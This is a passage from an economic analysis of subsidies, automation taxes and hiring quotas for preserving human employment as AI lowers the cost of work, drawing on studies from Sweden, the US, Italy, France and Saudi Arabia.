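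Even then, jobs would do little to give people power, because the jobs that stay human are those the economy can most easily do without. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". Judges might be an exception, since their power comes from the law.

The subsidy needed to maintain a worker's wage could rise gradually or suddenly, depending on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate slowly and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for AI to learn a task, a worker's wage drops suddenly when AI learns the last task the worker could have moved to, and the subsidy would have to rise just as suddenly.

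### Jobs that might need no subsidy

In Restrepo's view, enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and he doubts that many people would insist on a human instead. In *Discussion*, a response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that people watch sport for the human struggle, which no amount of compute can supply. In the break-even condition, an athlete's job has a very large q, so it needs no subsidy.

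Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that people keep merely because they are human. They think such jobs could hold wages up only if customers can tell people from machines, still prefer people when machines do the work better, and have enough income to pay for human work. The last condition could be a problem if most customers live on subsidised wages, because demand for human waiters and therapists would then depend on the same public budget as the subsidies.

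Some tasks may also stay expensive to automate for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The estimate covers only visual tasks and predates today's far more general systems, so it is weak evidence about office work, but it illustrates that a machine able to do a job may not do it more cheaply than a person.

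Restrepo's account of wages may be too hopeful for other reasons. His zone without AI protects workers only if they do not compete with AI companies for land, energy or minerals. Restrepo concedes this, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of these resources. Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers much less certain, and add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth. Korinek and Juelfs describe a worse outcome in which machines become so efficient that a person's market wage no longer covers the cost of staying alive. In that case, nearly everyone could fall in the $0.50 row of the table.

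### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give a reason to slow automation that holds even for someone who cares only about profits. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in wages, but workers are also customers, so every firm in the industry loses some of that worker's spending. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for the firms as a group, even if they all foresee this.

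Their model has N identical firms, each deciding what share of its tasks to hand over to AI. A task costs w when a worker does it and R when AI does. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their lost wages from new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore costs the industry

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in lost sales. The firm that automates the task bears only ℓ/N of this.

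The model also assumes that each further task is harder to hand over, with k measuring how quickly the difficulty grows. A firm stops automating when the next task would cost more to hand over than it saves, which happens at a share of (w − R − ℓ/N)/k. Firms that maximised their joint profits would count the whole of the lost sales and stop at (w − R − ℓ)/k. As long as both shares lie between zero and one, the excess automation is

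ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

A monopoly has no excess, because it bears the whole loss itself. The excess grows as more firms compete.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an AI cost of 30% of the wage, λ = 0.5, η = 0.30 and a very large number of firms. At a wage of $30 an hour, AI costs $9 and saves the firm $21, while the industry loses $10.50 in sales. If k equals the wage, firms automate 70% of their tasks, although 35% would maximise their joint profits. Giving any weight to workers' income as well would lower the best share further.

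A basic income does not change these shares in the model. Everyone receives it, employed or not, so it adds the same amount to sales however much a firm automates, and the gain from replacing one more worker stays the same. Benefits that go only to people who have lost their jobs reduce the excess by raising η, but they remove it only if they replace all the lost income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore favour a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that other firms lose, which is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or about $10.50 an hour in the example. They see basic income as a useful addition because it raises living standards, although it does not slow automation.

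Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument depends on lost wages reducing sales. Korinek and Juelfs reject the general belief that an economy needs workers' spending, because people can also spend income from capital or public benefits, and firms can buy machines to make more machines. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do consider owners who spend some of their profits. By their formula, the excess automation in the worked example disappears once owners spend half their income on the industry's products. They also acknowledge that the clearest sign of the trap, falling profits during mass layoffs, would require larger job losses than any so far. Nobody has yet shown that automation is going too far in the way the model describes.

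### Paying firms to keep workers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare the automation tax with retraining, basic income, a tax on capital income, shares for workers and private bargaining. They do not test a payment for keeping workers, but their equations can be extended to cover one. Suppose the government pays a firm s for each task that a person still does. Automating one more task now loses the firm s in subsidy as well as ℓ/N in sales, so the firm stops at

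(w − R − s − ℓ/N)/k.

A tax of s on each automated task would lead to the same share. In the worked example, a subsidy of $10.50 an hour would cut automation from 70% to 35%.

The tax and the subsidy have very different effects on the budget. In an industry with 10 million jobs, the tax would raise about $74 billion a year from the 35% of tasks that AI does, while the subsidy would cost about $137 billion a year for the 65% that people do. The government is therefore about $210 billion a year worse off with the subsidy than with the tax, and firms are better off by the same amount before counting the taxes that fund the subsidy. Those higher profits could attract more firms, which in this model makes the excess slightly larger. Funding the subsidy with a tax on profits would leave firms' automation decisions unchanged, but a tax on wages would take away some of the spending that the subsidy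 protects.

This corrective subsidy does not rise as AI gets cheaper, because ℓ does not depend on R. With the same parameters, a $10.50 subsidy would prevent all automation at a replacement cost of $20. At $5, firms would automate 48% of tasks instead of 83%, and at $0.50 they would automate 63% instead of 98%. The subsidy works this well only because, in the model, some tasks are very expensive to hand over. If handing over tasks cost nothing, $10.50 would save no jobs at a replacement cost of $5 or less. The subsidy would have to be higher if AI also produced more per task, because each firm would then automate to take customers from its rivals.

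### The case for phasing out work

Korinek and Juelfs ask who should work if a society wants to maximise total welfare. An hour of work is worthwhile only if its output is worth more than the free time it takes up. Extra output matters less to people as machines make society richer, and human work may add less output as AI improves. They conclude that society should phase out work, starting with people who produce little and do not enjoy their jobs, and should share income equally whether or not people work. If machines produce enough, nearly everyone should stop working.

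The size of the subsidy is a poor measure of what society gives up. Suppose AI can do a job for $0.50 an hour, and the worker, after allowing for anything enjoyable about the job, values free time at $8 an hour. The subsidy itself only moves income from taxpayers to the worker, as a grant of the same size would. Society loses $7.50 an hour by keeping the job, because the worker gives up free time worth $8 to do work worth $0.50. The job is worth keeping if its other benefits are worth at least $7.50 an hour.

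Some people like their work so much that they should carry on even if it produces nothing useful. They would need an income, but nobody would have to pay them specifically to work. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that most people are like this, citing a Gallup finding that about 65% of US employees are not engaged in their work.

They would still subsidise work if it benefited other people, for example by creating social ties or political stability, or if workers underestimated how much it did for them. In words, their formula for the best subsidy is

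s = (benefit to others + benefit the worker overlooks) ÷ value of an extra dollar to the worker,

with both benefits measured as the gain in welfare from a little more work. Harm to others, such as traffic congestion from commuting, counts against the subsidy and can turn it into a tax. The replacement cost does not appear in the formula. If the benefits stay the same, the subsidy rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar means less to them.

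Human control would count in the formula as a benefit to others. If a worker can stop a harmful machine, everyone gains, but the employer has little reason to pay for that. This would justify subsidizing jobs according to how much control they give people, rather than paying the same subsidy for every job.

Korinek and Juelfs suspect that in the long run society could find better ways than work to provide these benefits. They point out that losing a job harms people's health and families, while retirement on average makes people happier, so the harm depends partly on how society treats people who don't work. But they accept that attitudes may take a generation to change, and that in the meantime governments may want to support jobs for people who want them.

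### Taxes that favour machines

The case for a modest subsidy now is stronger because some tax systems encourage firms to automate even when the machine is hardly better. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) conclude in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the US system does this. In a summary of their research for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Brown reports that the average tax rate on labour was 25% over the last few decades, while the average rate on capital, such as equipment, software and buildings, fell to 5% in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings puts the labour rate at over 28.5% and points to bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct much of the cost of an investment immediately.

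As a rough illustration, the tax on a worker who costs $30 an hour is $7.50 at a rate of 25%, while the tax on a machine that costs the same is $1.50 at 5%. A subsidy of about $6 an hour would cancel the difference. By the break-even condition, it would protect jobs that would cost $24 an hour or more to automate.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best mix of labour and capital taxes would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. The employment gain would be about 6.6 million jobs at today's level of US employment. More modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%, and adding a tax on automation would then improve efficiency further. Little output would be lost because firms gain little productivity from the last few tasks they automate.

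*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* deals with capital in general, but a similar tax bias applies to AI that firms buy as a service. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that an employer that replaces staff with AI no longer owes payroll tax on them. The paper considers a tax on companies' use of AI, which would recover the lost revenue and make it slightly more expensive to replace workers.

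Critics dispute both the diagnosis and the remedy. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, uses the example of supermarket self-checkout machines to object that Acemoglu and colleagues leave out the useful things cashiers can do once they no longer work the tills. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, rejected a related MIT report's comparison of taxes on labour and machinery, and warned that taxing machinery more heavily would slow wage growth (ITIF, 2020).

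A wage subsidy or a payroll tax cut largely avoids that warning, because it makes people cheaper without making machines more expensive. Acemoglu and colleagues find that lower labour taxes could raise employment much more than the capital tax cuts of 2000 to 2018 did. But correcting the tax bias can save only jobs in which people and machines cost nearly the same. A firm that can replace a $30 worker for $5 would do so even under a neutral tax system.

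## Who gets the money, and how many jobs does it add?

How much a wage subsidy achieves for its cost depends on how many jobs it adds and how much of the money reaches workers. Employers can keep part of the money by holding pay down. Economists call the split between employers and workers the incidence of the subsidy. Researchers have measured both the incidence and the number of jobs added in many schemes, most of them meant to help young, poor or long-term unemployed people. Most schemes added far fewer jobs than they paid for, and the workers' share varied widely.

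### How employers and workers divide a subsidy

Suppose a government starts paying 10% of office cleaners' wages. Cleaners now cost firms less, so firms want more of them. If many people are waiting for cleaning work at the current wage, firms can hire them without offering more, and the firms keep the saving. If hardly anyone else wants to clean offices, firms outbid one another until pay rises by nearly 10%, and the cleaners get the money.

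Most markets fall somewhere between these extremes. Where they fall depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of labour demand, δ, is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when labour becomes 1% cheaper. The elasticity of labour supply, σ, is the percentage by which people offer more work when pay rises by 1%. Suppose the subsidy is s per cent of the wage and pay rises by x per cent. Labour then costs employers s − x per cent less, so they want δ(s − x) per cent more of it, while workers offer σx per cent more. Pay settles where the two are equal, which gives

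workers' share of the subsidy = x/s = δ/(δ + σ)

rise in employment = s × δσ/(δ + σ).

Workers keep most of the money when employers respond strongly to costs and few other people come forward to compete for the jobs.

Katz (1996), in *Wage Subsidies for the Disadvantaged*, guessed that for low-wage Americans the supply elasticity was about 0.4 and the demand elasticity about 0.5. At those values, a 10% subsidy would raise pay by 5.6% and employment by 2.2%. If the demand elasticity were 0.1, as some research on minimum wages suggests, pay would rise by 2% and employment by 0.8%. Katz acknowledged that reasonable people could choose other elasticities and get very different answers.

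On his preferred figures, the government spends nearly five years' wages for each job it adds, because it has to subsidise 100 existing jobs to get about two more. Workers in the existing jobs do get a raise, so the subsidy can be a decent way to increase low pay even if it is an expensive way to add jobs.

In this simple theory, it makes no difference whether the government pays the employer or the worker. Paying workers draws more people into the labour market, which lets employers offer lower wages, so everyone ends up where they would have been if the employers had been paid. Katz explains that the choice can matter in practice if a minimum wage or some other obstacle stops wages from adjusting. In that case, paying employers raises employment more, while paying workers raises their incomes more.

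### Who kept the money in Sweden and the United States

Sweden provided an unusually clean test in 2007 and 2009, when it cut the payroll tax employers pay on young workers from about 31% of wages to 15.5%. By 2009 the lower rate covered everyone who turned 26 or younger during the year, in existing jobs as well as new ones, and the government's payroll software applied it automatically. A worker of 26 then cost 12% less to employ than a nearly identical worker of 27. According to the standard theory, firms should have competed for the younger workers until their pay rose enough to cancel the difference.

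*Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) used records covering the whole population and found no jump in pay at the age limit for the tax cut, even five or six years after the reform. Young workers therefore received none of the tax cut relative to slightly older colleagues. Neither minimum wages nor old contracts explain this, because there was also no jump among the best-paid fifth of young workers or among new hires.

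Some of the tax cut still reached employees indirectly. Saez and colleagues compared firms where young people made up a large share of the payroll with firms where they made up a moderate share. The first group received a bigger windfall, by about 2.4% of labour costs, and then grew faster in sales, profits, capital and staff. In those firms, the pay of workers too old to qualify for the tax cut also grew 2.6% more than that of similar workers in the comparison firms. It seems that firms could not easily pay a 25-year-old more than a 28-year-old doing the same job, so they shared part of the windfall with all their workers.

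Swedish firms may have shared the money with workers because of union bargaining. Collective agreements cover about 90% of Swedish wage earners, and Saez and colleagues warn that their results might not hold where unions are much weaker, as in the United States. If union bargaining is the reason, Swedish workers got their share because they already had some bargaining power. That matters for the question of control, because we could not count on the same result from a subsidy introduced to make up for lost bargaining power.

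American evidence on low-paid workers is less encouraging. The earned income tax credit (EITC) tops up the earnings of low-income families, mainly those with children, and pays nothing to families without earnings. Rothstein (2009), in *Is the EITC Equivalent to an NIT?*, simulated a small expansion of the 1992 credit, assuming a labor demand elasticity of 0.3. In the simulation, mothers gained 83 cents for each dollar the government spent. Employers gained 36 cents because more women looked for work, which lowered wages. Women without children lost 18 cents because they competed for the same jobs at the lower wage and did not qualify for the credit. Employers captured 55% of each extra dollar that went to single mothers, the group the credit is chiefly meant to help.

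Rothstein ran the same simulation for a negative income tax (NIT), which pays the most to families with no earnings and less as they earn more. Some mothers worked less, which made labour scarcer and raised wages. For each dollar of public money, mothers gained $1.32 and childless women gained 23 cents, while employers lost 55 cents. Because people could receive the NIT without working, it strengthened their position in the labour market, which the payment that required work had weakened.

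These figures depend on the elasticities that Rothstein assumed. If demand were perfectly elastic, mothers would keep the whole dollar of the credit. But Watson (2020) reached a similar answer using data from 1995. It found that women as a group gained 63 to 72 cents for each new dollar spent on the credit, compared with 65 cents in Rothstein's simulation (the gain to mothers minus the loss to childless women).

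### Jobs that would have existed anyway

A subsidy can reach workers in full and still add few jobs. Suppose employers hire 100 people with a subsidy. They would have hired 50 of them anyway, which evaluators call deadweight. Another 20 are chosen over unsubsidised applicants to the same firm, which is substitution. A further 10 work for firms that use the subsidy to undercut their rivals, who then employ 10 fewer people, which is displacement. That leaves 20 additional jobs from 100 subsidies, so if each subsidy costs $10,000 a year, each additional job costs $50,000 a year.

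Small errors can change the result a lot. If deadweight were 60 rather than 50, only 10 jobs would be additional and each would cost twice as much.

Real programmes have often done worse than this example. In *What Works Among Active Labour Market Policies* (2000), a review of evaluations for the OECD, Martin reported that deadweight and substitution together accounted for around 90% of subsidised jobs in studies from Australia, Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands. That is about ten subsidies per additional job, before counting any displacement. Bishop and Montgomery (1993) studied the Targeted Jobs Tax Credit, a US subsidy for hiring disadvantaged people, and concluded that at least 70% of the credits paid for workers the firms would have hired anyway. Katz found that the same credit modestly raised employment among disadvantaged young adults.

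Sweden's tax cut had even more deadweight because it covered existing jobs. It raised the share of young people in the labour force who had work by 2.1 percentage points, to about 85%, so roughly one subsidised job in 40 was additional. Each tax cut was worth 16% of a young worker's pay, so each additional job cost more than six times a young worker's pay. This figure doesn't account for the extra tax revenue and lower benefit payments that came with the new jobs, or for whatever good the money did elsewhere in the firms. The scheme cost about 0.8% of GDP a year.

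The Paycheck Protection Program comes closest to paying firms to keep people employed. In the spring of 2020 the US Congress offered businesses with fewer than 500 employees loans worth up to ten weeks of payroll. It promised to forgive the loans if the firms kept up employment and wages and spent most of the money on payroll. Congress later relaxed these conditions, and the government forgave nearly every 2020 loan whose borrower asked. By the time the programme closed in 2021 it had lent about $800 billion, and firms employing 94% of the workers at eligible businesses had taken part.

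*The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) compared firms with 401 to 500 employees to firms with 501 to 600, most of which did not qualify. Employment in the two groups fell in parallel until the loans began. A month later, employment relative to its pre-pandemic level was about 4% higher in the smaller firms. The gap was under 2% by July and had gone by September. Not every eligible firm borrowed at once, so the effect on those that did was larger, at 4% to 10% in mid-May. At that rate, a firm with 100 employees received up to ten weeks' pay for all of them and kept four to ten it would otherwise have lost.

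Autor and colleagues compared early borrowers with later ones among firms with fewer than 50 employees and found a bigger effect, about 12% after five weeks. About two-thirds of it came from firms that stayed open or reopened when they would otherwise have been shut. The 2020 loans saved between 1.98 and 3.0 million job-years (one job for one year), depending on how much weight the small firms get. Each job-year cost between $169,000 and $258,000, or 3.4 to 5.2 times median earnings, according to the same team's more technical *An Evaluation of the Paycheck Protection Program Using Administrative Payroll Microdata* (2022).

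Only 23% to 34% of the 2020 money went to wages that workers would otherwise have lost. Most of the rest went to business owners and shareholders, and about three-quarters of the programme's benefits went to the richest fifth of households. Autor and colleagues do not conclude that Congress was foolish, because it had no system for finding out which firms were in trouble, and building one would have delayed the money until it was too late. A government worried about AI has more time. It could require firms to show which jobs they would automate and what the machines would cost, although firms would know much more about this than the officials checking their claims.

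Another way to reduce deadweight is to pay only for employment growth. The US tried this in 1977 and 1978 with the New Jobs Tax Credit, which covered half of the first $4,200 of each worker's wages, but only for growth of more than 2% over the previous year. Katz notes that such rules reduce windfalls but add complexity, and that they encourage firms to let employment swing up and down or to reorganise on paper. They would also work badly in an automating economy. If a subsidy would lead a firm to keep 80 of its 100 workers instead of 20, it would save 60 jobs, but a growth-only rule would pay the firm nothing because its workforce still shrank. To reward the firm for those jobs, the government would have to know how many workers it would have kept without help, which the government cannot observe.

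Katz reports that some rich countries gave firms a reason to threaten layoffs by subsidising only those that said they were about to cut jobs. AI would make such threats easier to support, since any employer could produce a price quote from an AI supplier.

Narrow targeting can leave a scheme little used. A US credit was available to employers who hired people from a work programme for welfare recipients, but employers claimed it for no more than a fifth of the participants known to have found jobs. They may have disliked the paperwork, or taken eligibility as a sign that something was wrong with the applicant.

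### Jobs taken from other people

Deadweight is hard to measure, and displacement is harder, because the people who lose out may never have heard of the programme. Comparing people who qualify with people who do not can also count the same job twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. Suppose a city has 100 jobseekers who qualify for a subsidy and 100 similar ones who do not, and employers would have hired 50 from each group without it. With the subsidy, they hire 55 who qualify and 45 who do not. Total hiring is still 100, but the comparison shows a gap of 10 jobs.

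*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a French experiment designed to avoid this mistake. The programme gave intensive job-search help to educated young people who had been out of work for some time. The researchers randomly chose what share of eligible jobseekers in each of 235 local areas would be offered help, from none to all, and then randomly chose which individuals got the offer. This let them compare people who were passed over in areas where many others were offered help with people in areas where nobody was.

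After eight months, jobseekers who were offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But part of the gain came at the expense of those not offered help, especially where the labour market was weak. The gain also faded with time. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

Job-search help does not make workers any cheaper, so it gives firms little reason to create jobs and mostly changes who gets the existing ones. A wage subsidy lowers the cost of labour and should displace fewer people, but the evidence is mixed. Dahlberg and Forslund (2005) compared Swedish municipalities between 1987 and 1996 and estimated that for every 100 people in subsidised work, ordinary employment fell by about 65. That subsidised work included a good deal of public relief work as well as help for private employers. They found no clear displacement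 from training programmes.

A later Swedish study, *Targeted Wage Subsidies and Firm Performance* (Lombardi, Skans and Vikström, 2018), is more favourable. It found that firms which hired through subsidies went on to do much better than other recruiting firms that had looked just like them beforehand. The difference became less clear after a 2007 reform took caseworkers out of the approval process, which suggests that caseworkers had been picking suitable firms and workers. These results are compatible with Dahlberg and Forslund's, because a firm can do well with its subsidised staff while a competitor in the same town shrinks, and only a study of the whole town would count both.

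During the 2009 recession, France introduced a hiring credit that cut social contributions for firms with fewer than ten employees when they hired low-wage workers. Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits*, found that employment rose in the eligible firms and wages did not. They attributed much of this to the credit being unexpected, temporary and limited to jobs whose wages could hardly move. In their model, a permanent credit with flexible wages would have cost much more per job. This weakens the case for using hiring credits against AI, because the replacement of workers would be lasting and the credit would have to last as well.

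Korpela's *Displacement effects of the Finnish hiring subsidy* compares regions that unexpectedly stopped granting new hiring subsidies in 2015, for funding reasons, with regions that continued. Over the next year, in the regions that stopped, wages from subsidised jobs fell by €37.2 million, or 32%, among people with poor job prospects. The loss of employment could have been smaller, because some of those people, or others who had been competing with them, could have found unsubsidised jobs instead. Comparing all employment in the two sets of regions accounts for deadweight, substitution and displacement together, which a comparison of individual firms cannot do.

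Much of the disagreement about displacement therefore comes from studying different policies, at different points in the business cycle, over areas of different sizes. Estimates of displacement are likely to be high when a programme helps some jobseekers get ahead of others for a fixed number of jobs, and low when it preserves the jobs of workers whom no other employer was about to hire.

Italy's short-time work scheme falls into the second group. *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2022) estimates that the scheme eliminated only 0.03 jobs at other firms for each job it saved during the recession after 2008.

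### What happens when the payments stop

The Italian scheme replaces about 80% of the pay that workers lose, up to a monthly cap. At its height in 2013, short-time work covered almost 5% of the Italian workforce and cost about 0.5% of GDP. Firms could generally use the main recession scheme only if they had more than 15 employees and fell under certain administrative codes, some of which dated from the 1970s. Giupponi and Landais could therefore compare firms in the same narrow industry that differed mainly in their code and size.

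Firms on the scheme cut hours per worker by 40% and employed more people, by a similar proportion. These estimates imply that the firms used about an eighth fewer hours of work in total. Hourly wages did not change. Using a model of the Italian labour market, Giupponi and Landais calculate that without short-time work the unemployment rate would have been 1.8 percentage points higher during the recession.

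Most firms used the scheme for about a year, and the gains in employment disappeared as soon as the payments ended. Two years after starting short-time work, workers had earnings and benefits worth only 65% to 70% of their earlier level. After two to three years, they were barely better off than similar workers whom other firms had laid off at the start. Workers in firms that had been highly productive before the crisis did significantly better than laid-off workers, but those in unproductive firms had no lasting advantage.

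Firms in the bottom quarter for productivity were also almost four times as likely to join the scheme as those in the top quarter. The scheme kept their workers from moving to stronger firms, and in the model this lowered the productivity of the whole economy by about 2%. Giupponi and Landais still think short-time work makes sense for a sound firm that has run out of cash in a temporary slump, but Italy's slump turned out to be long-lasting.

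Trials in poorer countries had similar results. In Jordan, Groh, Krishnan and colleagues (2016) gave young women leaving community college a voucher that paid an employer the minimum wage for up to six months. Employment among the women rose by 38 percentage points while the vouchers were valid, but most of that gain disappeared after they expired. De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2019) subsidised wages for very small businesses in Sri Lanka, most of which had no paid staff. The owners hired people, but the subsidy had no lasting effect on employment, sales or profits.

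Some subsidies have raised employment even after the payments stopped. In a South African trial by Levinsohn, Rankin and colleagues (2014), young people who received a wage voucher were still more likely to have a job after it expired, although few employers had claimed the money. Saez, Schoefer and Seim returned to the Swedish tax cut in *Hysteresis from Employer Subsidies* (2021) and found that its effect on youth employment doubled in the longer run. Workers were still more likely to have a job after they grew too old to qualify, and youth employment stayed high two years after the government abolished the tax cut. When those later years are counted, the scheme looks much better value than it did at one additional job in 40.

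A temporary subsidy can have lasting effects if, while it runs, a worker learns the job, an employer discovers that young recruits are better than expected, or a solvent firm gets through a bad year. In *What Works?* (2018), Card, Kluve and Weber combined more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes and found that average effects were near zero at first and grew over two or three years, with the largest gains in programmes that built skills. Most of those evaluations compare participants with non-participants, so they may miss displacement.

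### What would change if AI could do the work

Workers would probably keep more of the subsidy. If firms can buy as much equally good AI work as they like for $5 an hour, none will spend more than $5 of its own money on an hour of human work. Firms that compete for workers will pay $30 an hour if the subsidy is $25 and $31 if it is $26, so every extra dollar of subsidy goes to the workers.

If firms have a close substitute for people, a small change in cost leads them to switch, so the demand for human labour in the incidence formula is very elastic. The table shows the effects of a 10% subsidy with the supply elasticity held at 0.4. The first two rows are the cases Katz considered. The last column is the total cost of the subsidy divided by the number of jobs added.

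| Elasticity of demand | Workers' share | Rise in pay | Rise in jobs | Years' wages spent per additional job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 5.6% | 2.2% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 93% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.1 |
| 50 | 99% | 9.9% | 4.0% | 2.9 |

As demand becomes more elastic, workers' share of the subsidy approaches 100% and the cost of adding a job falls. The gain in jobs levels off at 4%, because a 10% rise in pay attracts only 4% more work. The formula holds only for small subsidies, so the table shows the direction of these effects but can't be used to calculate them for a subsidy of 83% or 98% of the wage.

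It also assumes that employers compete for workers, which they may not do if they can manage without them. Imagine a town with one large employer that receives $25 an hour from the government for each person it keeps. Its workers' only alternative is unemployment benefit. The employer could offer them $20 an hour instead of $30, collect the subsidy and be $10 better off than if it used AI. A minimum wage or a union agreement could prevent this. Paying the $25 directly to the worker could also largely prevent it, because the employer could then hold back only the $5 that would have come from its own money. Who receives the subsidy might therefore matter a lot here, although it makes no difference in the textbook case.

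If wages are fixed by law or custom, a subsidy saves either all the jobs or none. When the wage is $30 and automating the work costs $5, a subsidy saves no jobs until it reaches $25, at which point it saves them all. Anything above $25 goes to the employer, as the tax cut in Sweden did at first. In today's labour market, a slightly larger subsidy brings slightly more jobs, so estimates from it would be a poor guide to the effect of a subsidy below or above $25.

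Deadweight, the share of subsidised jobs that would have survived without help, should fall as AI spreads. Suppose AI can do 30 of every 100 jobs in an industry for $20 an hour and cannot yet do the rest. The government cannot tell which jobs are which, so it pays $10 an hour, or $20,000 a year, for all 100. Only 30 of the jobs depend on the subsidy, so each additional job costs about $67,000 a year. Some years later, AI can do 90 of the 100 jobs for $5 an hour, and the subsidy has to rise to $25 an hour, or $50,000 a year. Because 90 jobs now depend on it, the cost of each additional job falls to about $56,000, but the total bill rises from $2 million to $5 million a year.

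Substitution and displacement are harder to predict. A subsidised worker who does work a machine would otherwise have done takes nobody else's job, which suggests that both would be small. But if AI left only a limited number of jobs for people, subsidising some workers would, like the French job-search programme, change who got those jobs without adding any. The risk would be greatest if a scheme covered one group, such as recent graduates, and left out similar people.

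The evidence on temporary subsidies applies least well to an automated economy. Young Swedes kept their jobs after the tax cut ended because by then they were worth employing at the full tax rate. If AI does the same work for $5 an hour, a worker paid $30 would have to become six times as productive as the AI before an employer would keep them without a subsidy, and the AI is likely to be improving too. A few workers might manage this by moving into tasks that AI does badly. The others would keep their jobs only until the subsidy ended and their employer had time to replace them.

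## Do employment quotas work better than payments?

A wage subsidy is expensive partly because the government pays for many jobs that would have existed anyway. Under a quota, the government avoids this expense by requiring firms to employ people at the firms' own cost. For the firm, though, a quota works much like a tax and a subsidy combined.

Suppose a firm needs 100 hours of work and can buy each hour from AI for $5 or from a person for $30. Without a quota, it would buy all 100 hours from AI for $500. If a quota requires people to do 20 of the hours, the total rises to $1,000, with $600 going to people and $400 to AI. The extra $500 is equivalent to a $5 tax on each of the 100 hours that funds a $25 subsidy for each of the 20 human hours.

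Many quotas come with a fine for each unfilled place. The table shows how the firm responds to different fines per missing hour of human work.

| Fine per missing hour | Human hours | Cost to the firm | Fines paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $500 | $0 |
| $10 | 0 | $700 | $200 |
| $20 | 0 | $900 | $400 |
| $30 | 20 | $1,000 | $0 |

The firm hires nobody until the fine reaches $25, which is also the smallest subsidy that would lead it to hire. The fine therefore has to rise as AI gets cheaper, just as the subsidy does. If the government leaves the fine at $20, the firm pays it as a tax and hires nobody.

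A subsidy lowers the cost of production, so the firm may expand. The quota in this example instead doubles the average cost of an hour's work, from $5 to $10. If higher prices then reduce sales so much that the firm needs only 80 hours of work, it has to employ people for only 16 of them.

### Saudi Arabia's quotas for citizens

In 2011, foreigners held about 90% of private-sector jobs outside oil in Saudi Arabia. Employers preferred them because they accepted lower wages than Saudis and had weaker legal protection. Saudi Arabia is therefore a useful, if imperfect, comparison for an economy in which employers prefer AI.

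That June the Ministry of Labor launched Nitaqat, which set a minimum share of Saudi staff for each industry and size of firm. A construction company with 50 to 499 employees had to be at least 6% Saudi, while firms with fewer than ten employees were exempt. Firms that missed the target lost the right to renew their foreign workers' visas, within about six months for those furthest behind and nine months for the rest. The ministry therefore punished firms by cutting off their cheaper workers instead of fining them. The equivalent for AI would be to limit a firm's access to computing power.

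Peck (2017), in *Can Hiring Quotas Work?*, used the ministry's records to follow about 117,000 firms over the first 16 months. Comparing firms below their quota with similar firms just above it, Peck estimated that existing firms employed 63,000 more Saudis than they would have without the quotas. Firms founded during the period employed another 30,000. The estimate of 63,000 is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from a loss of 57,000 jobs to a gain of 184,000. A narrower test of only the firms near the cutoff gives firmer evidence that the quotas led to hiring. Those firms hired about one Saudi for every four they needed to meet their quota.

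The ministry claimed 250,000 new jobs for Saudis in the first year. Peck estimates 258,000 if every firm above its quota serves as a comparison. But firms with many more Saudis than their quotas required lost some of them, apparently to firms below quota. Allowing for this reduces the estimate to 63,000. A quota, like a subsidy, can therefore cause displacement.

The quotas also caused about 11,000 firms to close, raising the share that closed over the period from 19% to 28%. Total employment at the regulated firms, including new ones, was about 846,000 lower than it would have been without the quotas. That is nine jobs lost by foreign workers for each one gained by a Saudi. Peck thinks a slower introduction would have done less damage. Much of the loss came from the visa restrictions, so a quota enforced by fines might have eliminated fewer jobs.

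The closures were concentrated among firms that started with no Saudi employees. The quotas had no statistically significant effect on closures among firms that already had at least one. Peck suggests that hiring the first Saudi involved large one-off costs. For instance, the law required separate workspaces and entrances for women, and many firms had no experience of recruiting Saudis.

Quotas can also be justified when employing a new group involves one-off costs. *Missing Women, Integration Costs, and Big Push Policies* (Miller, Peck and Seflek, 2021) found that Nitaqat led all-male firms to start employing women and greatly increased the employment of Saudi women. Once a firm has built a workspace for women, a woman may be as profitable to employ as a man, so the change could outlast the quota. A company designed to run without people would face similar costs, such as setting up premises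 and hiring managers. But after covering those costs, it would still be spending $30 on human work that AI does for $5.

Peck also warns that one can't tell from the ministry's records whether registered Saudis did meaningful work. According to reports cited in the study, some firms paid local people the minimum wage just to put their national ID numbers on the books. Cheap AI would make this more tempting. If AI can do a job for $5 an hour, a firm that has to pay a person $30 an hour anyway saves only $5 by having the person do it. If a desk and a supervisor cost more than that, it is cheaper to pay the person to stay at home.

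### Paying the fine instead

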